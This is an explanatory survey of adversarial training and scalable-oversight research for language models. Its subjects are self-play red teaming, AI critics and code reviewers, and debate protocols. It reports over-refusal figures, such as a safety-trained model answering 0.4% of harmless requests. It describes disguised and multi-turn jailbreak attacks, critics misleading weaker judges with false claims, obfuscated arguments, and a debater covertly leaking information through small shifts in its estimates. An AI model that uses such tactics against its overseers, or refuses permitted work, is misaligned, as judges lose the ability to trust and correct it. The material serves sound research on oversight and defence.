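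After two rounds of the game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, improved only from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. Its accuracy at judging whether a particular step in a solution to these problems was correct rose more, from 55.4% to 67.5%. It also became better at rechecking its own work. On an easier set of problems, rechecking lowered the original model's score by 1.5 percentage points, because the model too often changed correct answers. After the game, rechecking raised its score by 0.7 points.

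When Wang and colleagues removed either critic, rechecking lowered the model's score on both sets of problems. They suggest that a prover trained with only one kind of critic learns to rely on criticism too much or to ignore it. A prover could win the full game by recognising the misleading critic's style, but that cannot explain the improvement on the test of individual steps, which involves no critic.

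The strength of the opponent also mattered. The first round improved Llama's mathematics only a little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the misleading critic being untrained and too easy to resist. The prover from the second round resisted that first critic 56.3% of the time, up from 24.0%, but both provers resisted the second critic less often.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers also use opponents to find out how a model can be made to produce harmful text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Of the half a million questions it wrote without special training, more than 18,000 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. When they trained it to provoke such replies, its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions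 contained the same word.

This is another case of mode collapse, and it has the same cause. The chatbot never changed, so the questioner could keep exploiting the first good weakness it found. Perez and colleagues proposed training the two models together, as in a GAN, so that the chatbot would lose each weakness after the questioner found it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, did this with a single model that plays both sides, a method known as self-play. The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It should make a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious, and it loses reward if it changes what the request is really asking for. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. A classifier then labels the exchange,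 and the defender gains or loses on two counts:

- It gains if its reply is harmless and loses if the reply is harmful.
- It gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses by doing the reverse.

The attacker's payoff is the exact opposite of the defender's on both counts. The second count keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything, a risk in safety training. Another method that Liu and colleagues tested made Llama-3.1-8B almost completely harmless, but the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless requests in one test, down from 92.4%.

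The table shows their results, in per cent, before and after self-play. The first column of figures covers disguised harmful requests, the second covers harmless requests that look harmful, and the third covers plain harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful replies | Needless refusals, suspicious wording | Needless refusals, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 0.8 → 3.4 | 12.8 → 11.0 |
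| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 5.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 0.8 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 1.6 → 6.4 | 7.6 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 47.8 → 13.8 | 0.8 → 19.4 | 1.2 → 8.0 |

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 95%. For the models that already had safety training, reductions of that size came on plain harmful requests, which these models rarely complied with anyway. Llama's compliance rate, for instance, fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, the reduction was between a third and three fifths. The training also made the models refuse a few more harmless requests that sounded harmful.

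### Safer in general, or only against this opponent

In theory, self-play can make the defender safe against every attacker. Suppose the defender scores −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a refusal, and above 0 for a safe and useful reply, while the attacker tries to lower that score. If one request still drew a harmful reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and bring the defender's score to −1. Neither side can gain by switching strategies at equilibrium, so the defender's score would already have to be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

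The argument is correct, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it does not show whether training reaches the equilibrium. The harmful replies that remain in the table suggest that training stopped well short of it. In addition, "harmful" here means whatever the classifier labels harmful.

The practical argument for training against a changing opponent is that it covers a wider range of attacks than a fixed set does. Liu and colleagues trained one defender only on a fixed set, and it quickly became almost perfect on those attacks. On a separate test of disguised requests, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after training on the fixed set and 37.2% after self-play. On another collection of attacks, the two kinds of training produced nearly equal rates, 10.4% and 10.6%. The self-play model also refused slightly more of the harmless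 requests with suspicious wording, 3.1% against 1.2%.

The attackers in self-play also used a much broader range of tactics. Against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of the attacks used one tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, though the classification lists 35.

A harder test uses attackers that were not part of the defender's training and that adapt to its replies. Liu and colleagues tested three such attack methods and scored the results with different classifiers from the one used in training, so the defender could not do well just by having learned to satisfy its own classifier. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, a method that keeps rewording a single request succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. A method that searches for effective wording by optimisation fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. But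 a method that plans an attack over a whole conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, and it succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model. The defence may have carried over less well to this method because the attacker in training used only single-message attacks.

So training makes the defender safer against attackers other than its own opponent, but the gain is much smaller against different kinds of attack. These adaptive tests compare the trained models with the originals, so they don't separate the benefit of training against a changing opponent from the benefit of any safety training.

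The second premise therefore holds only in part here. An opponent in training is good at exposing faults, but its failure to find more is weak evidence that none are left. Perez and colleagues noted that an outside attacker needs to succeed only once. If each harmful request had an independent 10.8% chance of working, an attacker who made seven would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

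## Proposer and critic

The opponents described so far work during training, and the developer removes them before the client sees anything. A critic can also stay on duty afterwards and examine each answer that the client receives. This takes three steps:

1. The proposer produces an answer.
2. The critic reads the task and the answer, and either reports a fault or passes the answer.
3. The judge reads the answer and the critic's report, checks the disputed point as well as it can, and accepts or rejects the answer.

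The critic is useful only if its report contains something the judge would not have worked out alone. That depends on the critic's skill and on what it is rewarded for.

### What earns the critic its reward

Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, which makes 240 justified flags and 70 false alarms. Of the 310 flagged answers, 240 are wrong, or 77%. Of the 690 answers that the critic passes, 60 are wrong, or 9%. The judge can then focus on the flagged answers instead of treating every answer as having the same 30% chance of being wrong.

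If the client instead gives the critic one point per flag, the critic does best by flagging all 1,000 answers. The flags then carry no information, because 30% of flagged answers are wrong, the same share as among all answers. The footbridge rule of one point per real fault doesn't fully solve this. The critic loses no points for false alarms under that rule, so it can flag everything and collect 300 points instead of 240. The official needs ten minutes to check each flag, so checking 1,000 flags takes about 167 hours, compared with 52 hours for 310.

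The reward therefore has to include a charge for false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. They want it to report the findings that maximise

P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F.

Here S is what the client saves if the finding is correct, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. If a finding is correct with probability *p*, reporting it pays when *p*S − V − (1 − *p*)F is above zero, which means when

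*p* > (V + F) / (S + F).

With S = 10, V = 1 and F = 2, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. In the example, a critic scored by this formula gets 2,400 − 310 − 140 = 1,950 by flagging its 310 suspects, but only 3,000 − 1,000 − 1,400 = 600 by flagging everything. If the penalty for a false alarm is 8 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50%.

How readily a critic should flag mistakes depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accept an oversensitive critic during training, where an automated check should catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer that people use, they chose to miss some real mistakes to avoid false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They warn that using one critic for both purposes risks failure in both.

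Rewarding a critic for the flaws it finds requires a judge who can tell a correct finding from a false alarm. If the judge goes by how convincing a finding sounds, the critic gets the most reward by sounding convincing.

### From self-critique to CriticGPT

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to find flaws in summaries, including their own. The models learned by imitating human-written critiques. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. People who could see the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to mislead.

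The same models also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the critiques caught up with the yes-or-no judgements as models grew. They concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they do not describe in their critiques.

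This gap matters because a judge can check a stated flaw, such as the missing snow load, and the check may settle the question. In the example above, a bare "yes, it has a flaw" still leaves a 23% chance that the answer is fine.

Self-critique and self-correction involve no rivalry, but CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, had its own reward for criticising code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe its training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and tested it on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that the critic missed at least one time in three. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as CriticGPT's reward.

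The critic was rewarded for predicted human approval, which it could in principle earn through style rather than accuracy. Inserting bugs into the code tied the reward more closely to accuracy, because a rater who knew the bug could check whether a critique had found it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse.

On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about fifty minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues think some people could certainly do better.

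CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance was best. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

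In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but finding suspicious answers is part of a critic's job.

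### A critic for a weaker judge

CriticGPT's judges were people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic also helps when the judge is a weaker model. They used 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is right, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples and fill in a grid exactly.

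One strong model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The critic read the proposer's answer and said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and the judge, which could see the task and the whole exchange, decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues call this debate, although the critic chooses its own side instead of defending an assigned one. In the instructions for the programming problems, the critic loses if it disputes an answer that the judge then finds correct. If the answer is correct and the critic agrees, both players win. So the critic has a reason to attack only answers it believes are wrong. However, these rules appeared only in the prompt, and the models were not trained on them.

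The experiment scores judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. F1 measures how well a judge picks out one class of answers, such as the wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for right answers. In the earlier example, a judge that approves all 1,000 answers is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0 for wrong answers and 1,400/1,700 = 0.82 for right ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that rejects exactly what the critic flags is 87% accurate. Its F1 is 480/610 = 0.79 for wrong answers and 1,260/1,390 = 0.91 for right ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.85.

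The table compares consultancy with debate. The change in macro-F1 is in points, or hundredths. The last column gives the percentage of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 |
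| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, with gains of about 7 to 16 points. The low end comes from the larger Qwen pair, whose gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

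Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judges did not reject more correct answers. If the verdicts are used as a training reward, false acceptances are worse than false rejections because they reinforce faulty reasoning in the proposer.

On the logic puzzles, consultancy helped the Claude judge recognise correct answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. Compared with seeing only the answer, hearing the proposer defend it cut the judge's wrongful rejections from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, but raised its false acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%.

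The speeches added nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and that statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues estimate that stopping there cuts the Gemini pair's cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13, not counting the original answer. Giving the larger Qwen pair's judge a second unopposed adviser with its own answer to defend, rather than a critic, did not measurably improve the judge's score.

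### A usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of taking the critic's word for it. A critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, since this was true of every critic in the experiment, including the two that did not help.

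Their counts of the critics' verdicts give the same four figures as the example of 1,000 answers, where they were 80%, 10%, 77% and 9%.

| Critic | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Chance of error if flagged | Chance of error if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 85% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 97% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 92% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 83% | 21% |
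| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 19% |

Whether a critic helps depends partly on how accurate the judge is without it. The Claude and gpt-oss critics each caught about half of the wrong answers, and they misjudged 22% and 20% of all answers, respectively. When the judges saw only the answer, the Claude judge misjudged 37% and the gpt-oss judge 17%. Only the Claude judge made more errors than its critic, so only that judge stood to gain from its critic.

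To find out whether judges checked the claims, Elasky and colleagues had another model read transcripts and note whether the judge had done any work of its own. The judges in the three successful pairs had done some in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done some in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% under consultancy and 53% in debate. The prompt for the programming problems included an instruction to trace the program independently, so instructing judges to check is evidently not enough.

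One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated any *s* from *n* upwards as possible, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge reran the examples in the problem statement, tried one trivial case and approved the program. After the critic brought up the lower limit, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest sum for three nodes comes from a root with two leaves, which gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected *s* = 3.

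But the gpt-oss judge rejected an equally good objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for the input 0. The judge replied that the code had a special rule for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence, but the code had no such rule.

The premise that exposing a real fault is easier than inventing a false one held better for the puzzles than for the code. Critics disputed a right answer in 1% to 2% of puzzles but in 3% to 11% of programming problems. An invented error in a puzzle has to be consistent with several worked examples, whereas a false account of how a program runs can easily convince a judge that does not run it. One critic stepped through a correct program, skipped a line and reported a wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated its mistake.

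A critic helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B itself as the judge on the programming problems, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

In the three successful pairs, judges that saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic itself. The client could therefore have got about the same accuracy by accepting the critic's view without a judge. A judge that checks the critic is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and nobody had trained or told these critics to deceive.

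Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs is a small sample. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no advantage and the judge also checked less, so the experiment cannot show whether either problem alone would make debate useless. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which may explain part of the difference. All the tasks had answers that a program could verify, and it is not known whether the result extends to research plans or essays. The experiment measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train a proposer on them.

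Elasky and colleagues propose a test before deployment. The client takes a small sample of its own tasks with known answers, measures how well the critic and the unaided judge each classify them, and observes whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The client then uses the critic only where it has an advantage the judge can use. The test is sensible and takes little effort, but known answers are hardest to get for the tasks where a client most needs help.

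The tests used to score answers also have to be correct. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests after seeing a debate, but 30% after seeing only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the tasks and tests. One task describes a date range as including both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test was written to accept only nine. Both models wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval was counted as an error. Language models reviewed the tasks and found problems in 646 of them. A critic rewarded according to such tests would learn to defend their mistakes.

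### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies already use AI critics on a large scale. A developer or an AI system submits a change to a program as a pull request, which someone reviews before merging it. By October 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely. Of these comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could test its claims by searching the whole code base and running programs.

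Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms. After the company adopted it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although they may not have marked every finding they ignored. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still decides whether to approve the change.

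These are companies' reports on their own products, and studies of public projects have found less favorable results. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people suggested. That came to about 14,600 changes from AI and 14,500 from people, but developers also turned down about 73,400 AI suggestions and 11,200 human ones. Not all of these were false alarms, since a developer may decline a sound suggestion, but someone still had to consider them.

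Only 928 of the conversations involved an AI reviewer and AI-written code, and in 94% of those an agent was reviewing its own work. Related code changes followed 30.9% of the 928 conversations, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed code that people had written. OpenAI's reviewer and code generator also share one model. Much AI review of AI code is therefore closer to self-critique than to rivalry, and a critic from another provider might not miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

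*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9% of the 281 that only AI systems had reviewed, compared with 68.4% merged and 21.6% abandoned among the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They left the rest open. In 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue, as judged by keywords and a manual check.

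Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they have no comparison because they did not measure the noise in merged pull requests. People may also choose to review changes they already want. A low merge rate is not necessarily bad, because a good critic should stop some changes.

Trębacz and colleagues see a serious risk that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, 9% to 26% of the answers that the critics passed were wrong.

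## Debate before a judge

A critic's report can be wrong too, and a judge who cannot check the answer may be no better at checking the criticism. One remedy is to let the proposer reply, then let the critic reply to that, until the two disagree about something simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in this way on questions that people cannot judge directly. Their game has four rules:

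1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss.

In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the Alaskan summer, because each statement has to answer the one before it. If a debater switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, that counts as conceding.

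Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. If training debaters to win makes honesty the best strategy, the developer can later take a debater's first answer and skip the debate. This hope depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is close to the second premise of the argument for rival systems. Irving and colleagues leave the question of where the claim is true to experiments.

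### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a client wants to know how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but the proposer says 19 and the critic disputes it. The proposer must then split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to 19. The critic picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, and the proposer splits that half in the same way.

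| Disputed range | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

The proposer now has to maintain that 57 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 19, and declares the critic the winner. The judge has checked six small sums and one number without having to count the primes.

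If the proposer's total is false, at least one of the two half counts must also be false, because two correct counts never add up to a false total. An honest proposer is safe because every half that the critic could pick has a correct count. A dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take only 40 challenges. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to simulations. The proposer states the result at the end and at the midpoint, the critic says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

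### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the questions that a judge could answer alone in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the question's length. NP contains those where the judge can check an answer that somebody else supplies. A debate of two statements reaches further, because the judge can then rely on a rule of this form:

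the claim is true if there is an argument *x* such that, for every objection *y*, the judge still accepts *x*.

Each additional statement in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example.

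The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which would take unlimited computing power for the hardest of these problems. Even in the small example, the critic had to know the true count in each half to pick the right one. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

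The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise a digit from six of its lit pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then argued for different digits, one of them correct, and each revealed three pixels. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, or to 74.4% if the dishonest program did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Commitment helps here for the same reason as in the primes example, where the proposer could not change its total of 19. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates in words.

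### Flaws that neither side can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains what goes wrong when the critic has limited computing power. For example, two debaters might argue about whether a number several hundred digits long is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The proposer claims that it is prime anyway, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and asserts that none of them contains a factor.

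The critic knows that at least one of these ten assertions is false. To find out which, it would have to factor the number, and the RSA encryption system is secure only because nobody can do that efficiently. So the critic has to guess, and the range it picks will probably contain no factor. The proposer can subdivide that range too, and the critic's chances get worse with each round.

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it with reasonable effort. If the judge let the critic win by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic could use the same claim to defeat any long, correct argument.

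Factoring is an artificial case, but the same problem arose without prompting in 2020, when researchers had people debate physics problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that training could drift towards such arguments. The second premise fails wherever this happens, because exposing the flaw takes much more work than hiding it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the proposer writes out its whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The critic either accepts the argument or names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Either debater can also cross-examine copies of the other that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

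"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with little more computation than the problem itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

The protocol also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proposer leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its method. The proposer must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. The proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

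The guarantee now needs a stability condition. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* × δ. In an argument of 1,000 steps, errors of a tenth of a percentage point per step could add up to 100 points, which would make *K* about 1,000. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so it is constant for a fixed *K* but can still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written uses about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers rarely aim for tight numbers in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer.

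The proposer has the larger burden. For a big change to a program, it would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because nobody had to do that work.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings recursion back but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The critic only has to say how likely each claim is. After it has given a probability for the original claim, each round goes as follows:

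1. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After the last split, a person judges the claim that remains. The proposer scores if it correctly named the direction of the critic's error, and it scores more when the error is larger.

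Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. The proposer picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the proposer gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. The obfuscated argument no longer pays, even though nobody has found the flaw.

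Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy the proposer follows, some critic with comparable computing power can limit the proposer's average reward from false answers. However, the bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim, so "comparable" is a loose description when there are many. Three subclaims give a factor of 512, and ten give about a billion. The guarantee applies only on average over many questions, and the right critic depends on which proposer it faces.

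An honest proposer needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. Without this stability, a critic can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting such arguments as erring on the side of safety. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors found and corrected in 2026.

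The honest proposer is also guaranteed only a small reward, which would give training a weak signal. The guaranteed minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of splits, so with ρ = 4 and three splits it is 1/256.

### Checking claims at random

The same stability condition supports a simpler protocol, published in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

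Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it, and the proposer claims that 66 do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that picks one at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and the critic's chance would be 2%. The critic could then object that the argument is too sensitive. In these examples, ρ is the reciprocal of the critic's chance, about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

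With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. An honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject a claim. Running the debate 191 times therefore catches a false claim at least 95% of the time. If every claim splits into 99 others, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements.

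Honest play is now a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The guarantee holds for each individual question, not only on average as in the 2025 protocol, and the critic does not need to know which subclaims are false.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. The number of questions must grow roughly as ρ^d. When every step of an argument must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. With ten necessary subclaims at each of three levels, ρ^d is 1,000, which is the size of the whole tree. Most of the calculations for a footbridge are like this, because a single missing load can make the design unsafe. Random checks would then take the town as much work as checking everything, and it would again need a critic that can find the flaw.

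These protocols treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes in a simpler setting, where a person questions one AI system without a critic. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the judge in the random checks above wrongly rejected 1% of true statements, a true claim would survive all 191 debates only 15% of the time. The client would have to tolerate some losses and compare the loss rate with the rate expected for a false claim, which takes many more checks.

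### Winning with true statements

A debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several true statements that would win, and the rules let the debater choose among them. Suppose the critic of the footbridge could prove its point with either of two engineering reports, one of which also makes a particular steel supplier look good. A critic with a reason to favour that supplier can cite that report without lowering its score.

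The formal result covers only doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, the proposer states a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. The proposer can therefore shift all its estimates slightly up or down depending on some unrelated fact, which reveals that fact to anyone who reads the record. Small shifts do not affect who wins. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the information revealed, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

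The proof measures how much information gets through, but it does not show that a person would come to believe anything false, which would be the greater worry for a client. Holland and colleagues propose a partial defence in which the cross-examiner looks for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This reduces the vulnerability but gives the judge more work.

### Learning from verdicts

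These theorems all describe how well debaters can play, but debate is supposed to be a training method. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the theory should centre on learning. Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly through raw computation, and think the systems are more likely to do so by learning facts about the world that people don't know.

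In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face one question after another without knowing the judge's standards. They see the verdict after each debate but never the true answer. The researchers found that in some problems, opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. This is because cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict, whereas opponents choose theirs to win.

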